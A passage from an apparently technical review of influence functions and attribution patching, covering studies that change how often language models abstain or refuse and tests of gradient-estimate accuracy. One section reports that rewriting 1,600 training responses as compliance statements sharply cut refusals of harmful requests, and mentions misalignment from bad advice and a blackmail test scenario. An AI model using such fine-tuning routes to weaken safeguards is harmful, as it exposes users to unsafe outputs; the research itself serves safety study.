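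Scoring the corpus on an H100 graphics processor took 145 hours with Llama-3.2-1B and 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and some faster arithmetic. Unlike the scores for bad advice, these transferred well between models. When Coalson and colleagues used one model's scores to train another, the share of prompts with a toxic completion changed by at most 4.5 percentage points. Perhaps toxic wording has much the same effect on any model, while the effect of bad career advice depends more on what a model has already learned. If so, the influence scores for toxicity mostly measure a property of the text, and a classifier that worked on individual tokens might detect it with less computation.

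## Changing how often a model declines to answer

Deleting the bad advice with the highest influence scores made a model slightly less misaligned, but deletion was less dependable for changing *abstention*, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to pick training examples that should affect abstention. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight often failed to change abstention as predicted. When they kept the instructions and rewrote the responses, abstention rose or fell as intended. They conclude that influence scores can find useful places to intervene even when reweighting the same examples has little effect. Their comparison with random examples supports this, but rewriting might work equally well on any prompt that resembles the target questions.

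### Three ways to change the same examples

The training data were 64,000 examples from Tülu 3, an open collection of instructions and responses for many kinds of task. For the influence calculation, Luo and colleagues collected 300 separate questions, most of which have no known answer or rest on a false premise. One asks how long until artificial intelligence takes over the world. Another language model wrote one sentence declining to answer each question. The output to differentiate, f, is the average log-probability of these sentences. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to estimate how each training example affects f.

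They selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores (2.5% of the data), which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it. In one top-ranked example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines because she is fictional. In a bottom-ranked one, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the assistant compares them anyway.

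Luo and colleagues changed each set in three ways:

- *Deletion* removes the examples from training.
- *Upweighting* counts their loss twice.
- *Rewriting* keeps each instruction but replaces the response with a stock sentence. To encourage abstention, they used 80 ways of declining to answer. To discourage it, they used 20 declarations such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

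After each change, they retrained four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, starting each from its base model and keeping the data in the same order. They also made the same changes to random sets of 1,600 examples. Their main measure was *abstention recall*, the percentage of unanswerable test questions on which the model abstained, with a language model judging the answers.

### What the scores predict

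With N training examples, the influence formula predicts that doubling the weight of an example with influence score s changes f by s/N and that deleting the example changes f by −s/N. Upweighting the top-ranked examples or deleting the bottom-ranked ones should therefore encourage abstention, and doing the opposite to either group should discourage it.

The scores make no prediction about rewriting, because they come from the gradients of the original responses and a new response has a different gradient. The formula can cover this case if someone also scores the new response. Rewriting amounts to deleting one example and adding another, so

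estimated change in f = (score of the new example − score of the old one) / N

Suppose a top-ranked example scores 2, a bottom-ranked one scores −3, and either would score 5 if its response were rewritten as an abstention. The estimated effect of rewriting is then 3/N for the top-ranked example and 8/N for the bottom-ranked one. Luo and colleagues scored the examples again after rewriting them, and the scores rose for both sets, more so for the bottom-ranked set. But they didn't use the increase in score to choose examples, and didn't compare its size with the change in behaviour.

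For very small edits, calculus can also show which edit to make. Koh and Liang derived a formula for this. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used it to make imperceptible changes to 100 of an image classifier's 45,000 training images. In all 2,000 trials, retraining for one epoch on the edited data raised the probability of the chosen label for a test image. The results on small language models were weaker. Replacing a whole response is a much larger change than adjusting pixels, so a straight-line estimate is less likely to be accurate.

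### Reweighting and rewriting compared

When Luo and colleagues deleted or upweighted examples by rank, the effects were unstable and not reliably larger than when they did the same to random examples. Abstention sometimes rose, instead of falling as expected, after they deleted top-ranked examples or upweighted bottom-ranked ones. They also tried other weights, and sets of 800 and 3,200 examples, but larger changes did not consistently have larger effects.

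Rewriting responses as abstentions had a clearer effect, which generally grew with the number of examples. The table gives the resulting abstention recall, in percent.

| Model | No change | Random examples | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

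For each model, the better of the two selected sets beat random examples by 10 to 16 percentage points. Rewriting the selected examples' responses to express compliance lowered recall, again by more than rewriting random examples in the same way.

For Gemma3-4B, the exception, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples raised recall by less than two points more than rewriting random ones did, although rewriting the top-ranked examples worked very well. Its bottom-ranked set shares 12% to 15% of its examples with the other models' top-ranked sets, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that this partial reversal may help explain the result, but they haven't tested the idea.

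Higher recall didn't make the models better at deciding when to abstain. Accuracy, which also counts answerable questions, stayed within a percentage point of its original value for each model's best set, so the extra correct abstentions came with about as many wrong ones. Judging from the published figures, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples raised the share of answerable questions that OLMo2-7B declined from roughly 11% to 24%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, improved, as Luo and colleagues emphasise, but it can rise simply because a model that abstained too rarely now abstains more often. Other abilities changed little. On OLMo2-1B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by two or three points, but it fell by about as much after random rewriting.

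### Refusing harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, targeting refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the score on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A higher score is safer, and the model trained on the unmodified data scored 79.2.

| Change | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
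| Rewritten to refuse | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Rewritten to comply | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| Weight doubled | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| Deleted | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 |

Rewriting again had much larger effects than reweighting. When the new responses complied, rewriting random examples reduced safety almost as much as rewriting the top-ranked ones, and on another set of jailbreak prompts it reduced safety more. The influence scores helped more on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, where the safety score fell from 84.1 to 41.6 with top-ranked examples and to 63.1 with random ones. Apparently, 1,600 responses that declare compliance can make a model much less cautious, whichever examples are rewritten.

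When the top-ranked examples taught refusal, the model also did worse on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals of harmless prompts. Its score fell from 51.6 to 25.2. The score fell to the same value when the examples taught compliance, so over-refusal can't be the only thing that lowers it.

### Would any similar prompt do?

The gap between rewriting and deletion doesn't depend on influence scores. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes the same gap for examples chosen by topic. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data, with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model then often doubted that the year was 2026. Training on the dataset's original responses did not have this effect.

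The researchers then selected the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date. Replacing the responses to only these prompts with the OLMo responses removed the confusion about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail in a contrived test scenario, using 540 prompts that involved roleplay. Google DeepMind notes that replacing a response changes the model more than removing it does. After a removal, the model may also learn the behaviour from related examples that remain. Goodfire, which chose its examples with a probe, likewise reduced harmful responses more by swapping accepted and rejected responses than by deleting them.

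The evidence for influence scores is therefore that selected examples beat random ones when both are rewritten in the same way. Much of this advantage could come from the selected examples' resemblance to the target questions. A model that learns to abstain when asked for Alice's social security number will probably also abstain on other unanswerable questions, whereas learning to abstain on a coding request teaches it little about them.

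Several results fit this explanation. The gains were largest on the two kinds of question used to compute the scores. On questions that leave out necessary context, the selected examples often did worse than random ones. Examples at both ends of the ranking scored higher on a probe for unanswerable questions than the training data as a whole. On OLMo2-1B, selecting examples by the absolute value of their score also worked well, as it would if a large score of either sign mainly marked a relevant prompt. The OLMo2-1B ranking generally beat random selection when Luo and colleagues used it for the other three models, although its advantage varied.

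Luo and colleagues tested the explanation by rewriting the responses in the examples that the probe ranked highest. When the new responses complied, these examples had a stronger effect than influence-selected ones early in training, but not at the end. When the new responses abstained, the examples did much worse. Luo and colleagues think that many of them already contained an abstention, so rewriting them changed little. If so, the probe did worse because it ignored the original responses. A simple filter might fix that by excluding every example that already abstained before the probe, or a keyword search, selects the prompts most similar to the target questions. They didn't report testing this.

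They did compare EK-FAC with other ways of selecting examples, including TRAK, gradient dot products, gradient length and training loss, again only on OLMo2-1B. EK-FAC scores gave the largest lasting effects, and most of the alternatives stayed close to random selection when the new responses abstained. EK-FAC therefore seems to capture something that other gradient methods miss, but it is still unclear whether it beats a good search for similar prompts.

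### Why filtering worked on bad advice

Paulo and colleagues changed misalignment in the predicted direction by deleting examples, although this method was unreliable for changing abstention. Both groups used EK-FAC, but their experiments differ in several other ways.

| | Bad advice | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Examples deleted | 1,180 of 5,900 (20%) | 1,600 of 64,000 (2.5%) |
| Control of randomness | 12 runs per filter, with different initial weights and data orders | One fixed data order |
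| Training data | Bad advice on one subject | Many kinds of task |
| Starting model | Already trained to follow instructions | Base model |
| Target for the scores | The model's own answers, weighted by a judge's ratings | Abstentions written by another model |

The share of data removed could explain much of the difference. If the five-point drop from deleting a fifth of the career advice were proportional to the amount removed, deleting 2.5% would lower misalignment by about 0.6 points. The real effect might be somewhat larger, since the top 2.5% should matter more than the rest of the top fifth, but it would still be hard to detect, because results varied enough between checkpoints that Luo and colleagues had to smooth their curves. Their largest sets were 5% of the data, a quarter of the share removed in the bad-advice study. However, larger weights should have partly compensated for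 the small sets, and they didn't produce a consistent trend.

Fixing the data order removes one source of random variation, but deleting examples still moves later ones into different batches. Scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn were also inconsistent when Panda and colleagues reshuffled the training data. Averaging over 12 runs would make a weak effect of deletion easier to detect. The gains from rewriting are probably too large and too consistent across models to be noise.

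Deleting examples could also have less effect in a varied dataset, because other examples may teach the same behaviour. But the bad-advice data were highly redundant too, since deleting a random fifth of them made no difference. Using the scores to choose all of the training data had a much larger effect. Models trained on 5% of the bad advice gave misaligned answers up to 60% of the time with one selection and 20% with another.

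Filtering can also work when only some of the data is harmful. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, training on the 20% of examples with the lowest EK-FAC scores produced no misalignment. However, this mixture was much simpler than Tülu 3, and their model could already follow instructions. The base models in the abstention study had to learn this during the same training run, which could have changed how often they abstained for reasons unrelated to the selected examples.

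Another problem is that the influence formula predicts changes in f, the log-probability of particular sentences, while Luo and colleagues report how often the model abstained. A training example could raise f by teaching a short, formal style, without making the model abstain more often. Subtracting the gradients of confident answers, as the bad-advice study did with good answers, might have reduced this problem. Luo and colleagues also don't report whether reweighting changed f as predicted, so the failure could come from an inaccurate influence estimate or from a weak link between f and abstention.

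The small share of data and the lack of repeated runs seem the most likely explanations, but neither study varied these conditions enough to test either explanation. Deleting a fifth of the Tülu examples and retraining with a dozen different data orders would test both together. Measuring f in the same runs would show whether the target was the problem.

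## Attribution patching compared with direct intervention

Checking an attribution-patching estimate takes a single forward pass with one activation replaced, whereas checking an influence score can take hundreds of retrained models. Researchers have therefore compared tens of thousands of attribution-patching estimates with direct measurements. The two agree closely for most attention heads, but the estimates can be badly wrong for some of the heads that matter most. Correcting for curvature fixes many of these errors but makes a few worse. In one robot-control model, the estimates had no detectable relation to the measurements.

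### One head scored in two ways

The usual test case is the task from the first section in which John gives the bag and GPT-2 Small should predict "Mary". This task is called *indirect object identification* because the model must work out who received the object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the circuit behind this ability. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Because researchers already know many of the heads involved, they can check whether a faster method finds the same ones.

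Zhang and Wang scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on 50 prompts of this kind. For activation patching, they replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt with the names swapped, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct name. For head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11), the change averaged 0.765, the seventh largest of all the heads.

For attribution patching, they instead multiplied the step between the same two values by the gradient. This gave L4H11 a score of 0.174, which ranked it 27th and was the 4.4-fold underestimate mentioned in the first section. The log-probability must have changed faster later in the step than at its start.

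Nanda found that the gradient-based estimates in GPT-2 Small were good for attention head outputs and for the smaller quantities inside each head, although head L4H11 is an exception. The estimates were poor for the residual stream, as an earlier section described, and for the first MLP layer. That layer seems to act as an extension of the model's token vocabulary, so there is little reason to expect it to behave smoothly halfway between two tokens.

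Estimates for the residual stream are inaccurate partly because of *layer normalisation*, which rescales the stream to a fixed length before each layer uses it. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a patch changes it to (−10, 0). Making (10, 0) slightly shorter has no effect after rescaling, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The estimated effect is therefore zero, even though the patch reverses the rescaled stream. Rescaling does little harm to estimates for a single head, because a head usually changes the stream in a direction almost perpendicular to everything else in it. Nanda had expected residual-stream estimates to be nearly perfect close to the final layer, where little computation remains, but normalisation made them inaccurate there too.

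### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a *query* at the current token and a *key* at each token it can attend to. Comparing the query with each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues treated queries and keys as separate components. Patching either one changes the scores that go into softmax, which is where many of the worst underestimates arise.

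Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and the first scores 6 points higher. Softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.998. Patching that token's key changes the difference to −2, and the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But softmax is nearly flat at the starting point, with a slope of 0.0025 per point, so extending that slope over the 8-point change gives an estimated drop of only 0.02.

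Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the new attention weights exactly. They then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to them, so only the computation after the softmax is still approximated linearly. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. They tested the correction on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, patching in activations from a prompt about Beijing. The corrected estimates missed far fewer of the important queries and keys.

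How much softmax saturation matters depends on the patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that freezing the attention weights preserves 90% of the effect when a patch replaces a whole internal state. Most of the effect in those experiments therefore didn't pass through changes in attention, so handling softmax better could not have changed the estimates much.

### Effects that cancel

A component can change the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, patching gives a total of 0.5. A gradient-based estimate that gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the actual total.

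Kramár and colleagues look for such cases by computing one estimate per layer, each with the gradient through that layer set to zero. In the example, dropping the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 5. They then average the absolute values of these estimates. If the model has 36 layers and one carries the whole indirect effect, the average is about 0.19, nearly four times the original estimate. This is still well below 0.5, but it moves the component up the list, which is enough if the researcher then patches the top of the list directly.

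The method needs an extra backward pass for every layer. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that attribution patching had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is what strong cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

Cancellation depends on the pair of prompts, so it matters less when a study averages over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both fixes for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. The estimates ranked components only somewhat less well on two unrelated passages of ordinary text, where a patch changes many things at once, than on carefully matched prompts.

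Neither fix guarantees that the list is complete, so they also devised a test for missed components. After setting aside the components with the highest estimates, they patch random subsets of the others. If the subsets that contain a given neuron have about the same average effect as those without it, the neuron's own effect is probably small. Each forward pass gives some evidence about every remaining component, and a statistical test turns the results into an upper limit on the largest missed effect. The method relies on the effects of different components roughly adding up, and they may not if one component compensates for another.

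All these experiments test how well the estimates rank the components. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether the estimates were the right size, because they assumed that a researcher would patch the top-ranked components anyway.

### The error as a formula

Zhang and Wang studied the sizes. Write *a* for an activation, δ for the step to its new value, and M for the output number. A Taylor expansion gives

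M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The left side is the effect that activation patching measures, and ∇M · δ is the attribution-patching estimate. The error is therefore

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the activation, whereas influence functions use the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. The scalar δᵀHδ describes how quickly the slope changes along the step. The remainder reflects changes in the curvature. For a smooth function, its upper bound grows with the cube of the step's length, so halving the step reduces the bound to an eighth.

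Zhang and Wang use the curvature term in two ways. Dividing it by the estimate gives a *reliability score*:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |estimate|)

A score of 0.1 means the curvature term is a tenth of the estimate. At a score of 1, the term is as large as the estimate, so if the remainder is small, the real effect is either close to zero or about twice the estimate. Computing the score doesn't require patching anything.

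Adding the curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, to the estimate can also serve as a correction. This requires the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which takes two backward passes. The first computes the gradient, and the second differentiates the dot product of the gradient and the step δ. Half the dot product of δ and Hδ is then the correction.

If the step is long, the curvature at its start may be a poor guide to the curvature along the rest of it. The *multi-step* correction divides the step into K equal parts, computes the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results. The limit on the remainder falls with the square of K, so using five parts should reduce that limit to a twenty-fifth.

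The function tanh from the first section shows how the correction behaves.

| Step | First-order estimate | One correction | Four corrected steps | Real change | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.84 | −0.44 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.5 |
| 3 to 0 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.96 | −1.00 | 3.0 |

For the short step, one correction removes most of the error. For the step from 1 to 3, one correction overshoots, giving an estimate with the wrong sign and a slightly larger error than the original. This happens because the curve bends sharply at 1 but soon levels off, while a single correction extends the sharp bend over the whole step. In the last row, the high score correctly indicates that the original estimate is unreliable, but one correction recovers little of the missing effect because most of the bend is near the end of the step. Taking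 four steps works well in every row.

Taking the gradient halfway along the step is another way to include curvature. If the curvature is constant, this gives exactly the same answer as one Hessian correction. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that midpoint gradients came close to the measured effect of replacing a whole state at the position where the model gives its answer. But every component has its own midpoint, so each needs its own forward and backward pass.

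### Curvature inside and outside the component

It would be simpler to correct the estimate with the curvature of the component alone. A neuron applies a fixed function f to its input z, and the second derivative of f is easy to compute. But the output depends on z through the rest of the network as well. If g stands for everything after the neuron, then M = g(f(z)), and the chain rule gives

M″ = g″ · (f′)² + g′ · f″

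The neuron's own curvature, f″, appears only in the second term, where the downstream slope g′ multiplies it. The first term comes from the downstream curvature, g″. If f′ = 1, f″ = 0.1, g′ = 0.5 and g″ = 2, the full curvature is 2.05, about 20 times the neuron's own. Another neuron with the same f″ could have a much smaller g″, so knowing f″ doesn't help predict which neuron's estimate is worse.

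In three families of models, Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with f″ alone produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. They conclude that the dominant error comes from the network after the component, and that earlier fixes based on local behaviour are necessarily incomplete.

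This conclusion is sound for attention heads. The experiments patch a head's output, which comes after the softmax, so any curvature must arise later. But the paper's own figures for neurons are evidence against it. The table gives median errors for Pythia-410M.

| Patched component | Attribution patching | After one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, after the function f | 4.3% | 4.0% |
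| Neurons, before the function f | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Patching a neuron's input to its value on the other prompt has the same real effect as patching its output to the corresponding value, but the estimate's median error is eight times as large for the input. The only computation between the two is f, so most of the error for neuron inputs must come from f. The failed correction doesn't contradict this, because it used f″ alone and left out the factor g′, which varies from neuron to neuron.

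The simplest remedy is to patch neurons after the nonlinearity f, so that f does not have to be approximated. Kramár and colleagues did this for that reason, and they likewise computed softmax exactly instead of approximating it. This kind of local correction works when a component feeds directly into the nonlinearity, but correcting the errors for head outputs and the residual stream requires information about the rest of the network.

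Zhang and Wang also compared their correction with a version of Kramár and colleagues' two fixes, which they had to implement themselves. For head outputs in Pythia-410M, those fixes reduced the median error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and one curvature correction reduced it to 1.0%. This is only a loose test of the earlier method, because the softmax fix is meant for queries and keys rather than head outputs, and Zhang and Wang describe the gradient-dropping step differently from Kramár and colleagues.

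### The five most important heads

Median errors mostly reflect heads that contribute little to the task, so Zhang and Wang relied mainly on their own version of relative error, described in the first section, which covers only the five heads with the largest measured effects. The tasks in the table are the one with Mary and John ("names"), completing a sentence with a later year than one already given ("years"), and completing factual statements ("facts"). All figures are percentages.

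| Model and task | No correction | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Five steps removed more than four-fifths of the error on names in GPT-2 and Llama. Pythia-410M behaved like tanh on the step from 1 to 3. One correction more than doubled its error, and five steps brought the error somewhat below its starting value.

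The results for facts are much less encouraging, and curvature may not be the main reason. Gemma-2-2B's error was still 40.7% after five corrected steps, although in principle taking more steps should bring the estimate arbitrarily close to the measured effect, because the small changes along the path add up to the total change. *Integrated gradients*, which averages the slope at many points along the path and needs no Hessian, had almost the same error with ten points, 40.6%.

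A stronger hint comes from Pythia-410M on names, where the error of integrated gradients rose from 17.3% with 10 points to 18.5% with 35, although more points should have reduced it. Zhang and Wang treat this method as the limit of achievable accuracy and don't explain the remaining error. It could come from limited numerical precision or from a difference between the quantity estimated and the quantity measured. Until someone finds the cause, the large errors on facts are not good evidence about how curved these models are.

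### When measuring is cheaper than correcting

A correction is useful only if it needs less computation than a direct measurement. Directly measuring one head's effect on one prompt takes a single forward pass. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes for five corrected steps on that head, and the correction also requires forward passes. Patching the head directly is therefore faster, and it is exact. The multi-step results help explain where the error comes from, but the method is hard to recommend for scoring individual heads.

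A correction could still save time if one calculation covered every component. Zhang and Wang describe such a calculation, which took 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching. But multiplying the Hessian by the steps of all components at once also adds terms for pairs of components, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ. These terms describe what happens when two components change together, so they are not part of the effect of patching one alone. Removing them exactly would require a separate product for each component, which again takes more computation than patching it.

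The joint calculation is probably best used as a screen. The researcher computes the reliability score for every component, then directly patches the components whose scores look suspicious instead of correcting their estimates. The screen may be unnecessary for attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, so patching every head takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, which is feasible for a small study. The screen would be more useful for neurons at every token position, which number in the millions or billions. A researcher could also patch a few components and use the errors in their estimates to adjust the others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) takes this approach, which the next section examines.

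### What the correction does for L4H11

One correction raises the score of L4H11 from 0.174 to 0.404 and its rank from 27th to 12th. The curvature term is the difference between the two scores, 0.230. The reliability score is therefore 0.230 / 0.174 = 1.32, a clear warning that the uncorrected score is unreliable. Even the corrected score is just over half the measured effect of 0.765.

For Zhang and Wang's example head, the curvature term accounts for 0.230 of the original error of 0.591 and the remainder for 0.361, so the supposedly dominant term is the smaller part. They report that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large outputs, because swapping the names changes those outputs by a large amount. The remainder also grows fastest when the change is large, so a single correction is least complete for the heads where it is most needed.

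The correction improved the list of important heads in GPT-2. The 20 heads that attribution patching scored highest included 19 of the true top 20, while the corrected scores identified all 20. Attribution patching also missed one head in the top 15 and one in the top 26, and the corrected scores again missed none. L4H11 must be the missing head each time, because it belongs in all three lists but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The improvement at these three cut-offs therefore comes from recovering a single head. A researcher who directly patched the 27 heads with the highest estimates would also have found it.

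The correction did not improve the ranking of all 144 heads. The Kendall rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.568 before and 0.567 after, although the estimated sizes of the effects became much more accurate. On the task with years, where the initial errors were larger, five corrected steps raised the share of the true top five heads found in GPT-2 from 70% to 83%. Better scores for single heads do not necessarily give a better circuit. A later section discusses this issue and GIM, another modified gradient method.

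### How well the reliability score detects errors

Zhang and Wang tested how well the reliability score detects unreliable estimates for 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. They counted an estimate as unreliable if its error exceeded 50%, and flagged every component with a score above 0.3. They caught 89% of the unreliable estimates this way, but only 36% of the flagged components actually had unreliable estimates.

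| | Unreliable | Reliable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 520 | 920 | 1,440 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 2,100 | 2,160 |

About 16% of all estimates were unreliable, so a flag roughly doubles the chance that an estimate is unreliable. A low score is more informative, because only about 3% of unflagged components had large errors. The score is therefore more useful for deciding which estimates don't need checking than for finding the bad ones. In pairs of one unreliable and one reliable component, the unreliable one had the higher score 70% of the time.

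Many of the mistakes seem to involve components for which errors hardly matter. When Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the shortest steps, the score ranked such pairs correctly more than 97% of the time in every model they tested. Leaving out the quarter with the smallest real effects had the same result. The second filter requires patching every component first, but the step lengths come from the two forward passes that attribution patching already requires.

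The best threshold for choosing which components to correct varies. For GPT-2 on a task involving names, correcting only the heads with scores above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. In a broader test, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M and reduced the median error by 10%, while in Gemma-2-2B it flagged 19% and reduced the error by 30%. Patching a random sample of components directly would show whether a threshold suits a new model.

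The score also rises sharply when the estimate is close to zero, because it divides by the estimate. This helps identify saturated components whose real effect is large, but it also flags components that do nothing. The score measures curvature only at the start of the step, so it can miss an abrupt change that begins further along.

### Agreement in one robot model and none in another

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in models that generate robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, both of which combine a vision-and-language model with a separate module that produces the movements.

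Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions by substituting synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that weren't in the scene, or deleting the instruction. They then patched activations at different layers of the movement module and measured the effect on a loss that compares the model's predicted movement with a recorded demonstration. They computed attribution-patching estimates from 10,000 recorded moments and checked some of the layers by activation patching.

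For GR00T N1.7, the estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. For π0.5, the figures were 0.089 and 0.097, neither distinguishable from zero. The close agreement in GR00T N1.7 is perhaps the more surprising result, because changing a whole layer's activations is a large step, and Nanda found that estimates for such steps were poor in GPT-2.

In π0.5, the most striking failures were estimates with the wrong sign. At four layers, the estimated effects were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35, at least 38 times as large in magnitude. These cases don't account for all of the disagreement, because excluding them raised the rank correlation only to 0.25 and hardly changed the ordinary correlation.

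Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output, and that reversing a direction may push some layers past a threshold. Depth alone can't explain the errors, since the module in GR00T N1.7 has 32 layers and its estimates were accurate. The two models also receive language differently. The movement module of π0.5 shares attention layers with its language model, while GR00T N1.7 has dedicated layers for the instruction. The models differ in many other ways, and no experiment has yet isolated the difference responsible.

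Good agreement between the estimates and activation patching on one model did not guarantee good agreement on the other, even though both were tested on the same benchmark with the same altered instructions. For π0.5, reversing directions had the largest positive estimated effect of the five changes, but activation patching showed that the effect was negative.

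## Correcting attribution patching with a few exact measurements

When a researcher patches a few components directly, the results show both the effects of those components and the errors in their gradient-based estimates. If the estimates for other components have similar errors, the researcher can correct them without more patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, a method based on this idea. On single prompts, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 11% to 26% compared with using the same amount of time for direct measurements alone. Over many prompts, it removed most of the error on one task but increased the error on another, and it did not reliably help to find the most important components.

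### Where to spend 256 measurements

One MLP layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, so 256 direct measurements cover only 1% of them. The obvious way to choose what to measure is to patch the components with the largest estimates. Kramár and colleagues compared this with methods that use no gradients, such as patching whole blocks of components and then searching inside the blocks with the largest effects. Patching in order of the estimates found the most important components in fewer forward passes, so it is a strong baseline. But it doesn't correct the estimates for unmeasured components, and a component with a large effect doesn't necessarily have a large estimation error.

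Zhang, Zheng and Wang define an error as the measured effect minus the estimate, so a positive error means that the estimate was too low. They found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. Many errors on a single prompt share a sign, but in Gemma-2-9B, at least three-quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign in only 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

A component's error also tends to recur across prompts of the same task. In two Qwen models, attention heads' errors on one half of a set of 50 prompts correlated with their errors on the other half at between 0.57 and 0.81. These correlations include only heads measured on both halves, most of which had large estimates.

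### One correction for a whole layer

For a single prompt, Guided-AP sorts a layer's neurons by the size of their estimates, ignoring the sign, and divides them into eight equal groups. It patches eight neurons from each group, takes the median of the 64 errors and adds it to the estimate for every neuron that remains unmeasured. It uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the sample.

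The invented example below has nine components in three groups (A to C, D to F and G to I) and allows five measurements.

| Component | Estimate | Real effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| B | 8.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| C | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.9 | +0.4 |
| F | 1.0 | 1.3 | +0.3 |
| G | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| H | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| I | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

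Suppose the sample is C, E and H. Their errors are −1.0, 0.4 and 0.5, so the median is 0.4. We use the two remaining measurements on A and B. Adding 0.4 to the estimates for D, F, G and I makes all of them exact except F, which is 0.1 too high. Using all five measurements on the largest estimates would instead leave F, G, H and I uncorrected, with a total error of 1.6.

The mean of the three sampled errors is about −0.03, because C's error cancels the other two, so shifting by the mean would have barely changed the estimates. In real models, the median also worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task. On the John-and-Mary task in Gemma, for example, shifting by the median lowered the error by 17%, while shifting by the mean lowered it by only 5%.

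The 64 sampled measurements are worth making even though the largest estimates need measuring anyway, because the errors in the largest estimates can be a poor guide to the rest. The errors of A to E have a median of −1.0, and shifting F, G, H and I by that amount would raise their total error from 1.6 to 5.6. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang computed the shift from the 256 largest estimates, the error rose in eight of the nine settings. In Gemma it nearly doubled on two tasks. A purely random sample worked about as well there as one drawn equally from the eight groups, so the sample mainly needs to resemble the components it will correct.

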